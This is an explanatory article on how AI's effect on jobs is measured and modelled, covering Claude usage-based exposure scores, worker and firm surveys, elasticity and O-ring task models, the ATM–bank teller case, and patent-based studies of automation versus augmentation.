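The sum runs over the occupation's tasks, and s is each task's share of working time. F is 1 if Eloundou and colleagues rated a language model as able to halve the time the task takes, with or without additional software, and 0 if not. U is 1 if the task appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, and 0 if not. The weight w is 1 for fully automated use, 0.5 for augmentative use, and in between for tasks with both. The usage data come from August and November 2025.

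Computer programmers have the highest score, 75 percent. Customer service representatives come next, largely because of API use, and data entry keyers score 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, are in occupations that score zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, observed exposure is 33 percent, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94 percent.

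Massenkoff and McCrory interpret the gap between 33 and 94 percent as room for AI use to grow, and much of it probably is. Some tasks that AI could speed up hardly appear in the data. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it. The half weight on augmentative use also creates part of the gap. If people in computer and mathematical occupations used Claude for every feasible task, but always in an augmentative way, their score would be only about 47 to 50 percent. To close the gap, they would have to switch to automated use as well as adopt AI for more tasks.

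The choice of weight can also change which of two occupations looks more exposed. Here are two invented occupations in a law firm, with three possible weights for augmentative use:

| | Document clerks | Case researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time on tasks with automated use | 30% | 10% |
| Time on tasks with augmentative use | 30% | 60% |
| Time on tasks that don't count | 40% | 30% |
| **Score if augmentative use counts 0** | **30%** | **10%** |
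| **Score if it counts 0.5** | **45%** | **40%** |
| **Score if it counts 1** | **60%** | **70%** |

With Anthropic's weight of 0.5, the clerks are slightly more exposed than the researchers, but with a weight above two thirds, the researchers are more exposed. The usage data can't show which weight is right, because the choice depends on what one believes augmentation does to jobs.

Massenkoff and McCrory list the weight among their judgment calls and report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under many alternative choices, including different weights. That is reassuring for studies that only compare the most exposed occupations with the least exposed. But some of the agreement is automatic, since an occupation with no recorded use scores zero whatever the weight. Many occupations can also change position even when two rankings are highly correlated. Yin and Ogut compared the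 earliest and latest waves of the Economic Index data, fourteen months apart. The rankings had a correlation of 0.85, but 42 percent of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the list.

A positive weight also implies that augmentation threatens jobs, though only half as much as automation does. Augmentation might instead increase employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where Claude was used mostly to automate work and grew where it was used mostly to augment it. If augmentation raises demand for workers, a measure of displacement risk should give it a negative weight. At −0.5, the clerks in the table would score 15 percent and the researchers −20 percent.

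Any measure that weights tasks by time also depends on estimates of how much time each task takes. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) labels 37 percent of actuaries' tasks as highly exposed to language models, but estimates that these tasks take up 89 percent of their time. For massage therapists, the highly exposed share is smaller when measured by time than by number of tasks.

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* calls the measure a hybrid and warns that it is "not simply observed adoption", because AI use on a task counts only if the task passes a theoretical test. In practice the test excludes little, since 97 percent of Claude use is on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible.

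Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure, observed exposure, with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, while Eloundou and colleagues' score had no such relationship with the projections. This suggests that usage data add some information. But the result shows only that the measure partly agrees with the bureau's forecasts, which may be wrong. In Massenkoff and McCrory's early comparison with actual outcomes, unemployment had not clearly risen in the most exposed occupations, although hiring of young workers may have slowed.

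### Does automated use mean fewer workers?

At a hypothetical law firm, a paralegal hands Claude the routine letters that used to take her five hours a week. This appears in the usage data as automation. But the firm has a backlog of witness interviews, so she spends the five hours on those, and nobody loses a job.

At another firm, four paralegals each review nine contracts a week. They start going through the contracts with Claude, clause by clause, and each now reviews twelve. The usage data record only augmentation. But three paralegals can now handle the 36 contracts that used to take four, and if the number of contracts doesn't grow, the partners may not replace the next paralegal who leaves.

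The labels are accurate in both firms, but they describe who did what in a conversation. The number of jobs depends on how much work the firm has and what its partners decide, and neither appears in the data. The same problem affects a conclusion Anthropic draws from its 2026 data. In conversations about the work of higher-paid occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn as in those about lower-paid ones, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic suggests that this looks more like augmenting labor than displacing it, because people stay involved. The figures do show that people stay involved, but they don't show how many of them a firm needs.

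The finding in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* is the best evidence here that the labels are relevant to employment, since we would not expect meaningless labels to predict job changes. But occupations where people work back and forth with Claude may differ in other ways from those where people delegate to it. Work in the first group may be harder to specify, for instance, and demand for it may have been growing anyway.

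Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their Claude sessions. Those who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to do more of their tasks in the next year, but were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. If automated use mainly replaced the people who delegate, one would expect them to be more worried.

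These respondents may be optimistic because they were already enthusiastic about AI. Anthropic found that the pattern remained when it accounted for how long people had used Claude, but that is only a rough check on enthusiasm. Respondents were more pessimistic about their colleagues. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year. That would make sense if experienced workers delegate to AI what they used to delegate to juniors. In that case, the user benefits from the automated conversation, while the junior whose job is at risk may not appear in the data.

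Usage data generally miss job losses because a worker who loses a job to AI stops using AI at that job, and may never have used it. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data are better at capturing how AI assists the people who use a platform than how it replaces workers across the workforce.

### Whose work do the records describe?

People who use an AI product don't represent the workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut calculate that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of conversations in the consumer version of Claude and 52 percent in the API data, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of the workforce but generate 0.7 percent of conversations. Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely, so the choice of which company's data to use affects which occupations appear exposed.

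To test how much this matters, Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure score from different Claude and Copilot data and put each into the same statistical model of US employment. The largest estimated effect of AI was 1.9 times the smallest. With the same employment figures, a given increase in exposure went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points when the score used the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points when it used the latest.

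They then adjusted the scores to reflect each occupation's share of the workforce instead of its share of conversations. This weakened the relationship between observed exposure and the bureau's projections by 45 percent. It also changed the highest-ranked occupations from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

The adjustment is a useful warning, but the new ranking has its own problems. The occupations that rise to the top are very large, and Yin and Ogut acknowledge that if a score consisted only of conversation shares, their method would turn it into a list of occupations by size. They also describe observed exposure as weighted by the share of conversations, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory count a task in full once its use passes a threshold, which reduces the effect of a large number of conversations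 from programmers. The threshold doesn't remove the bias, however, because the tasks of people who rarely use Claude may never reach it.

A low score is therefore ambiguous. People may rarely use Claude for a task because AI is bad at it, because adoption is slow or because they use another product. For this reason, Mouchel and colleagues, who use Claude data to adjust their exposure index, treat usage as an anchor rather than the truth. AI built into other software may also go uncounted. If a law firm buys a program that drafts contracts with a competitor's model, none of that work appears in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's API data capture some embedded use, but only of its own models.

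Matching conversations to tasks adds further errors, because the method assigns a conversation to the occupation that usually does the task, which may not be the user's occupation. In Anthropic's survey, managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. The managers were presumably using Claude for other tasks, such as writing or analysis, which the method assigns to writers or analysts. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that workers use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and that some of these tasks become a regular part of how they work with it. If a paralegal starts building her own spreadsheets with AI, the records may show more exposure among data analysts and nothing new among paralegals.

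Many requests also fit tasks that are far more general than the work behind them. Yin and Ogut cite an analysis by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues, who found that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "Edit written materials or documents". Only 1.6 percent of workers have occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Most other workers who edit documents have jobs whose task lists describe editing in other words or leave it out.

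Finally, the companies that hold the data have a stake in the results. A company that sells AI may want customers to believe that its product can do a lot of work, and the public to believe that it eliminates few jobs. The published figures aren't necessarily biased. Anthropic lets anyone download its task and occupation scores, and its finding about young workers' hiring is unflattering. But outsiders can't read the conversations, so they can't check whether a classifier labeled them correctly or whether a different threshold for "significant" use would have made more sense.

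### What workers report

A survey can include people who don't use AI, and it can ask users what their job is instead of guessing from a conversation. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked workers' use of generative AI to their occupations and tasks in a nationally representative US survey. A July version of the paper reported that at least one in five workers used AI in 80 percent of occupations and for 40 percent of tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half did. Exposure measures explained only about half of the variation in use between workers. Like O\*NET's averages, every exposure score, including observed exposure, gives one number to a whole occupation and so hides these differences between colleagues.

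The survey shows AI use spread much more evenly across tasks than chat records do. Yin and Ogut report that the top 5 percent of tasks account for 19 percent of AI use in the survey and 57 percent in the chat data, and that the correlation between the two kinds of measure is below 0.4. Some of the difference comes from classifiers that assign too many conversations to general tasks such as editing. The survey also counts users, while the chat records count conversations. A programmer who starts 50 conversations a day and a nurse who starts one count equally in the survey, but the programmer counts 50 times as much in the records.

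Worker surveys have limits too. People may forget what they used AI for, or not realize that a program contains it. Most national samples are too small to give reliable figures for individual occupations. Like usage data, surveys about current jobs miss people whose jobs no longer exist.

### Why adoption rates differ

Even the share of workers who use AI depends on the source. Equitable Growth's column about the survey, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, puts the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs at 33 percent in August 2024 and 45 percent in May 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports results from the same series of surveys, gives 40.5 percent for August 2026. The drop is more likely to reflect chance or a difference in who answered than a decline in use. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults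 that summer and found that 45 percent of workers used AI for work at least once a month. A question about daily use would have given a lower figure.

According to the Harvard tracker, 40.5 percent of workers used generative AI in August 2026, but they spent only 5.3 percent of all working hours using it, an average of about five hours in a 40-hour week for each user. AI saved an estimated 2.1 percent of all working hours, equal to roughly two full-time jobs in a firm of 100 people. Lazer and colleagues found that the 9 percent of workers who save eight or more hours a week account for more than half of the total time saved. Neither survey's estimate of time saved shows whether employers used that time to produce more or to employ fewer people.

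Surveys of firms give different rates again, partly because of their wording. For example, the reported rate jumped after the Census Bureau broadened its question. The rates also depend on who answers. A manager may not know that employees use AI on their personal accounts, so a paralegal could truthfully report using AI while her firm reports that it doesn't.

Firms also differ in size. Suppose a town has one firm with 110 employees and nine firms with 10 each. Only the large firm uses AI, and half of its employees use it for five hours of a 40-hour week. All of these figures are then correct:

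| Measure | AI use |
|---|---|
| Share of firms that use AI | 10% |
| Share of workers employed by a firm that uses AI | 55% |
| Share of workers who use AI | 27.5% |
| Share of working hours spent using AI | 3.4% |

Firm surveys can help separate assistance from replacement because the person answering may know whether the firm cut a job or left one unfilled, which chat records and employees' accounts of their own tasks cannot show. The Census Bureau's survey distinguishes augmentation from replacement, but its percentages are shares of firms, so a company that replaces one task for five employees has the same weight as one that replaces it for five thousand. A manager who says that AI augments the staff may also plan to hire fewer people next year.

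## What decides whether AI raises or lowers demand for a skill?

Usage records and surveys can show that AI has taken over a task or sped it up. Employers may then want more or less of the skills involved, depending on how much more customers buy when a product gets cheaper, how the remaining work fits together and whether new work appears. Economists have models that connect these factors and show which numbers researchers would have to measure.

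### The task model

Many of these models build on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines do. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* summarizes their 2019 version. A technology has a displacement effect when machines take over tasks that people did, and a reinstatement effect when innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production can raise demand for a product and therefore for the workers who still help make it.

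In the simplest version, every task receives an equal share of spending, whatever it costs, and one equation contains all three effects:

W = s × Y

W is the total wages employers pay, Y is the value of everything the economy produces, and s is the share of tasks that people do. Displacement lowers s, new tasks raise it, and higher productivity raises Y.

Suppose people do 60 of the 100 tasks in an economy that produces $10 billion a year, so they earn $6 billion. AI then takes over six of their tasks. If output stays the same, wages fall to $5.4 billion, and output has to grow by 11 percent to bring them back to $6 billion. If people also gain three new tasks, which replace three that machines used to do, output has to grow by only about 5 percent. The worst case for workers is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology, one that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces,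 because it displaces them without adding much to output.

AI that only helps people do their tasks faster leaves s unchanged and raises Y, so in this version augmentation always raises total wages. That conclusion depends on the assumption about spending. Customers may spend less in total on a product once it gets cheaper, and then AI can reduce employment in that line of work even if people still do every task. The equation also doesn't distinguish between skills, so to work out demand for one skill, a researcher would need to know which skills the lost, remaining and new tasks use.

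### The same technology with opposite results

If a product needs one hour of labor per unit, split evenly between skill A and skill B, and AI halves the time for the A work, each unit then needs 0.75 hours. This example assumes that wages stay the same, the AI costs almost nothing, prices fall in line with costs, and each unit still needs the same amount of A work and B work.

The price falls to 0.75 of its old level. How customers respond depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Sales become 0.75^(−ε) times what they were. Multiplying sales by the labor in each unit gives total labor:

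L = 0.75 × 0.75^(−ε) = 0.75^(1−ε)

Demand for skill B rises in proportion to sales. Each unit now needs only half as much of skill A, so demand for skill A is half what the new level of sales would otherwise require.

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Total labor | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +15% | −13% | −42% | +15% |
| 1 | +33% | 0% | −33% | +33% |
| 2 | +78% | +33% | −11% | +78% |

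Every row has the same technology, tasks and exposure score. Total labor falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Demand for skill A grows only if the elasticity is above about 2.4, because sales must more than double to offset the halving of the time each unit takes in skill A. An occupation can therefore gain jobs while demand for one of its main skills falls.

The results are the same whether AI does half of the A work alone or helps a person do all of it in half the time, because both halve the hours a person spends on A work per unit.

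*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas) describes an extreme case in which ten workers each make one calculator a day until a new technology lets each make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. At the other extreme, *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that in the 19th century, power looms cut the labor in each yard of cloth by 98 percent, but factories came to employ more weavers. Since each yard took a fiftieth of the labor, factories must have increased their output more than fiftyfold. Some of that growth probably came from larger populations and higher incomes, so it can't all be attributed to lower prices.

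The results in the table also depend on the other assumptions. If firms keep half of the saving as profit, the price falls only to 0.875 of its old level. At an elasticity of 2, total labor then falls by 2 percent instead of rising by 33 percent. The table assumes constant wages, but if employers suddenly needed 78 percent more of a scarce skill, part of the extra demand would raise pay instead of adding jobs.

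The assumption of fixed proportions matters most for skill B. Some firms can use more of the work that AI makes cheaper and less of the rest. For example, a law firm might search more documents and interview fewer witnesses. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of A work to B work rises when A work becomes one percent cheaper relative to B work. With fixed proportions, the elasticity of substitution is 0. If it is 1 and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, demand for skill B falls by 16 percent instead of rising by 15 percent. In this example, AI that speeds up A work raises demand for skill B only if the elasticity of demand is greater than the elasticity of substitution.

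### Cash machines and bank tellers

Economists often use ATMs to show that automation need not destroy jobs. US banks began installing them in the 1970s, and the machines took over some of tellers' most common tasks, such as dispensing cash and accepting deposits. According to *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 with a teller. Bessen reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

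Multiplying 13/20 by 1.43 gives 0.93, so these two figures imply about 7 percent fewer tellers in urban branches. Yet in Bessen's national data, the total number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly, according to Conversable Economist's *atms and a rising number of bank tellers* (2015). The new branches can explain why teller jobs didn't collapse, but something else must have contributed to the national result, perhaps growth outside the cities or in the years before 1988.

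Deregulation also allowed banks to open more branches in the same period, as the economist David Autor notes in a 2015 paper that Oks quotes. Because ATMs were not the only reason for the new branches, it is hard to infer an elasticity from the case. Suppose ATMs cost nothing and tellers made up half of a branch's costs. Cutting tellers by 35 percent would then lower the cost of a branch by 17.5 percent, and a 43 percent rise in branches would imply an elasticity of about 1.9. If tellers made up only a quarter of the costs, the same rise would imply 3.9. Both numbers are too high if some of the branches would have opened without ATMs.

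Researchers who looked at different years drew different conclusions. Morisi (1996), writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, described an industry managing growing assets with fewer workers, and suggested that ATMs had contributed to the job losses, along with bank failures and mergers. She covered all commercial bank employment, not only tellers, which may explain part of the difference.

The skills that banks wanted from tellers also changed. Bessen writes that handling cash became less important and dealing with people more important, as tellers joined the "relationship banking team" and sold financial products to customers they knew. In the earlier example's terms, cash handling was skill A and personal service was skill B. But Bessen gives no figures for this shift, and it is easy to exaggerate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a career guidance page from August 2026, still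 lists mostly cash-counting and transaction-processing duties, and adds that tellers "also may recommend" the bank's products. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that the banks followed different strategies when they restructured lower-skill jobs, with different effects on tellers. It concludes that technology makes workplace changes possible but that managers' strategies determine what happens to jobs and pay.

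The number of bank tellers fell sharply after 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 tellers that year and projected a slight increase, to 567,300, by 2020, even though it expected online and mobile banking to reduce visits to branches. By 2025 there were 339,200 tellers, 39 percent fewer than in 2010, and the bureau now expects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. Estimates of the decline vary with the data used. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts it at nearly 30 percent since 2010, while Oks, who counts only full-time tellers, shows a fall of about half between 2010 and 2022.

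Oks argues that smartphones caused the decline in teller jobs. ATMs did some of a teller's tasks, but banks still needed branches, whereas mobile banking removed most customers' reasons to visit one. The timing fits this explanation, since the number of US branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023 (Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 2025). Oks adds that most of the closures were in wealthier areas, where people were more likely to adopt digital banking early. This is reasonable evidence that mobile banking was a major cause, though it doesn't measure how many of the jobs were lost because of it. The bureau also expects more capable ATMs and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers per branch, so ATMs may have replaced some tellers too.

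In the elasticity example, customers buy more of a product because its price falls. Mobile banking instead reduced demand for branch services at any given price, which no elasticity estimated from 1990s data could have predicted. A forecaster with accurate data on tellers' tasks and on what ATMs could do would still have needed to anticipate mobile banking.

### When the value of one task depends on another

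In many jobs, the value of one task depends on how well the others are done. A well-drafted contract is worth little if the paralegal misunderstood what the client wanted. So far we have ignored this and assumed that AI changes the time or cost of some tasks without affecting the value of the others. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which one weak step reduces the value of all the others. He named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

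Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to the tasks within a job. Imas explains the model step by step. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. Output is the product of all the qualities, not their sum. A firm can also have a machine do a task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines take over k tasks, the worker can spread the same hours over the other n − k, and output becomes:

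Y = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a paralegal splits an eight-hour day equally among four tasks, each done at a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over two tasks and does them equally well, the paralegal can spend four hours instead of two on each of the others. The quality of those two tasks doubles, and output rises from 1 to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Adding up separate tasks would give a smaller gain, because freeing half of a worker's time would only double output.

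| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if machine quality is 1 | Output if machine quality is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | None | 1 | 0.06 |

Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Even a machine that works half as well as the paralegal raises output if it takes over one task, because the paralegal then has more time to do the other three well. Automating one task can make the worker's remaining skills more valuable. An employer with such a machine would still want the paralegal to do most of the job.

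The model also implies that firms may automate several tasks at once. Suppose that each machine does its task as well as the paralegal and costs the equivalent of 1.4 units of output. Automating one task adds only 1.37 units, so the firm doesn't do it. Automating two adds 3 units and costs 2.8, so the firm automates both. A small fall in the price of AI could therefore lead a firm that had automated nothing to automate several tasks at once. Researchers who judge each task separately would not expect such a jump, and past adoption trends would do little to help them predict it.

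Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores that add up tasks "will overstate displacement when tasks are complements", that is, when better work on one task makes the others more valuable. This is a convincing criticism of adding up tasks, but it doesn't settle what happens to the number of jobs. As Imas points out, a more productive worker can still lose their job if customers don't buy enough of the extra output. If output per paralegal quadruples, wages stay the same and prices fall in proportion to costs, employment becomes 0.25^(1−ε) times its original level, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Employment then halves at an elasticity of 0.5 and quadruples at an elasticity of 2. Links between tasks make both the loss and the gain larger.

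The gains in the example also depend on the assumption that twice the time produces twice the quality. A second hour spent preparing for an interview probably adds less than the first. If quality rises only with the square root of time, automating two of the four tasks doubles output instead of quadrupling it. Extra time may add nothing to a task such as filing, which a paralegal either does correctly or doesn't.

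Firms have more reason to automate a job's last remaining task than its earlier ones. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. The firm must keep paying a worker who still has 19 other tasks, but it saves the whole wage if no others remain. Jobs built around a few core tasks may therefore be at greater risk than their exposure scores suggest. Imas contrasts long-haul trucking, which is mostly driving, with management consulting, which combines research, analysis, presentations and client relationships. The comparison is plausible, but the number of tasks in a job depends on who writes the list. One analyst might record "driving" as a single task, while another might separate highway driving, reversing into a loading bay and inspecting the truck.

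AI's effect on demand also depends on how exposure is spread across an occupation's tasks. Gans notes that two occupations with the same average exposure can differ greatly if AI affects a few tasks in one and every task slightly in the other. Menaka Hampole and colleagues have studied this difference with company data. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that pay may also move in the opposite direction to employment, depending on whether AI removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job.

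Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who interprets images and consults with physicians, while someone else checks the hospital's software. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine consultation and software checks in one broad job, or keep them as two specialist jobs. A skill that mattered little in the old job could become central to the new one. A study that assumes that occupations stay fixed would miss this change in demand.

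*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps and finds some evidence that their order matters. AI tends to carry out neighboring steps, and it does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. Suppose AI could find precedents and draft a memo, but a paralegal is slightly better at the step in between, choosing which precedents to use. The firm may still give all three steps to AI because passing the work back and forth takes time. AI would then replace a skill at which the paralegal is still better.

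### Why the assumptions about substitution matter

Small differences in assumptions can produce very different forecasts, even for the economy as a whole. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a formula for how much output would grow if AI could do some part of the economy's work in unlimited quantities:

Output after / output before = (1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

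Here c is that work's share of costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise total output by only about 2 percent, because everything else would still be scarce. With σ at 0.9, the gain would be 20 percent, and it grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

Jones and Tonetti, who use this kind of model to study automation and growth, set σ below 1 because they treat every task as essential. A low σ also means people remain valuable as long as machines can't do some of the essential tasks. Autor contrasts their model with Tom Davidson and colleagues' model of explosive growth, which sets σ at 1 within each sector and so rules out bottlenecks by assumption. Much of the disagreement between such forecasts is therefore about what value of σ to assume.

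### Which of the necessary quantities have researchers estimated?

The best-measured quantity is the time AI saves on a task. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 percent in workplace experiments, but more than 70 percent of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks.

Time savings alone are a poor guide to employment. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, which Autor's slides describe, professionals with access to ChatGPT did better work on a writing task and finished it in 17 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for those without it. If a whole occupation became faster by the same proportion, and the assumptions of the elasticity example held, employment would fall by 21 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 59 percent at an elasticity of 2. Noy and Zhang wrote that it was not obvious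 whether their results pointed to displacement or augmentation.

To predict which of these would happen, and to which skills, researchers would also need:

- The elasticity of substitution between AI and each skill. Economists have many estimates of how readily firms replace labor with capital in general, but few for AI and particular skills. The closest evidence that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite is a fall of 20 to 50 percent in demand for skills such as writing and translation on online freelance markets. These figures combine two effects, clients replacing freelancers with AI and clients ordering more text because it has become cheaper. Freelance clients can also buy one task at a time, whereas an employer has to reorganize a whole job.

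- The elasticity of demand for each product. Forecasters mostly assume a value or judge each occupation separately, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does. Past responses to small price changes may be a poor guide if AI cuts the price of a legal document by half. Customers may also respond to better quality, which price data alone would not show.

- The links between tasks. Demirer and colleagues provide early evidence on which steps firms give to AI together, but not on how much better people do the rest of their work as a result. To measure the focus mechanism, Gans recommends recording how much time workers spend on each task before and after their employer adopts AI, along with the quality of the tasks that people still do.

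- The rate at which new tasks appear, and the skills they need. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations, and Autor lists the number, speed and skill requirements of new tasks among the open questions. In the equation W = s × Y, a new task for people offsets the loss of an old one in full. Forecasters who count only the tasks that AI can take over are therefore assuming that this rate is zero.

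## Has any model of augmentation and replacement been tested on data?

Frank and colleagues' 2019 complaint about missing models of skills is now only partly justified. Economists have tested several models of augmentation and replacement on decades of employment and pay data, and found that some technologies raised demand for an occupation while others lowered it. But these tests mostly cover technology from before generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Studies of current AI tend to assume which tasks or skills it replaces.

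### Inventions that resemble the work and inventions that resemble the product

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, used the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 to separate inventions that replace workers from those that augment them. They compared each patent with every occupation's tasks, as listed in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, and with its job titles, taken from an index of tens of thousands that Census Bureau staff use to classify people's answers about their work. They treated the titles as a description of what an occupation produces. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks and as augmentation if it resembled the titles.

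For example, a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counts as automation because it resembles the tasks of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, who have less to do when clothes need less care. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation because it resembles the job title "Technician, fingernail". One patent can also do both for different people, as with a patent for securing data that augments computer scientists and automates work done by office machine operators.

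Occupations that are already growing may attract inventors, so simply comparing patents with employment could be misleading. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and used only the predicted part in their analysis. An occupation with 10 percent more augmentation patents had 0.36 percent more employment growth over a decade, while one with 10 percent more automation patents had 0.42 percent less.

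By these estimates, doubling an occupation's augmentation patents would raise its employment by about 2.5 percent over a decade, and doubling its automation patents would lower it by about 2.9 percent. If both doubled, the effects would nearly cancel out. This is close to what happens in many occupations, because the two kinds of patents tend to arrive together, with a correlation across occupations of 0.74 between 1980 and 2018. The estimates therefore depend on occupations where the two kinds diverge, such as machinists (more automation) and industrial engineers (more augmentation).

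The high correlation is the weakest point of the study. Autor and colleagues expected some correlation, since strong demand for a product encourages both kinds of invention, but they acknowledge that their method may also fail to separate the two cleanly. They inferred the split from wording and did not observe whether any employer used a patent to replace someone. The best evidence for the split is that the two groups of patents predict opposite changes in employment, which would be unlikely if the labels were arbitrary. Augmentation patents also predict where new job titles appear, while automation patents do not, but this evidence is weaker because the new titles come from the same census index that the researchers used to identify augmentation.

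The study also roughly estimates that 60 percent of US workers in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau added after 1940. The bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if 30 percent of an occupation's titles are new, about 30 percent of its workers hold them. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes later work by the same four economists, who found that 18 percent of workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. Neither figure shows how quickly AI will create new work. The bureau's index of titles can't show how quickly old work disappears, because the bureau doesn't systematically remove outdated titles.

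An invention that augments an occupation may still harm the people already in it. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) also used patents to separate labor-saving from labor-augmenting technology, but it followed individual workers in US administrative records. Both kinds of technology predicted slower earnings growth for people already in the affected jobs. With labor-augmenting technology, the losses fell mainly on older or highly paid workers, perhaps because new tools made some of their experience obsolete. This doesn't contradict the results of Autor and colleagues, who counted the jobs in an occupation, because an occupation can grow by hiring newcomers while its experienced workers' earnings grow more slowly.

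*Augmented Human Capital* (2026) reports the opposite relationship between augmentation and automation. It used language models to score how much AI could augment each occupation. Across 430 occupations, the scores had a correlation of −0.79 with Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, which the paper interprets as confirmation that augmentation and automation are opposites. But scores of occupations' exposure to language models usually correlate negatively with Frey and Osborne's, whether or not they are meant to measure augmentation, so the new index may mostly pick out desk jobs. The paper compares the index only with other scores, which can't show whether it measures augmentation. The patent measures have the advantage that researchers have compared them with later changes in employment.

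### Why accounting clerks and inventory clerks went opposite ways

Computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but the two occupations then changed in opposite directions:

| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
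| Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute the difference to which tasks the computers left for people to do. Accounting clerks lost simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept problem solving that requires training. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks and were left with counting, stocking and weighing. More people could do that work, so employment rose and pay fell. The argument depends on the assumption that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks.

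Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing task descriptions from the 1977 Dictionary with those in O\*NET in 2018. They rated a task as requiring more expertise if its description used words that are rare and specific to one field, such as "conduit" for an electrician. This measure predicts pay well, even among occupations whose workers have similar education. It works badly for managers, whose task descriptions contain vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

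They then estimated how changes in an occupation's tasks were related to changes in its pay and employment, compared with other occupations:

| Change over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5% |
| The number of tasks rises by 10 percent | +3.3% | +14% |

The standard deviation here measures how much occupations differed in expertise in 1980. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations in ten years is large. In clerical work, where expertise rose most, the average rise was about 0.03 per decade. By these estimates, a rise of that size would raise pay by about half a percent and lower employment by 1.6 percent.

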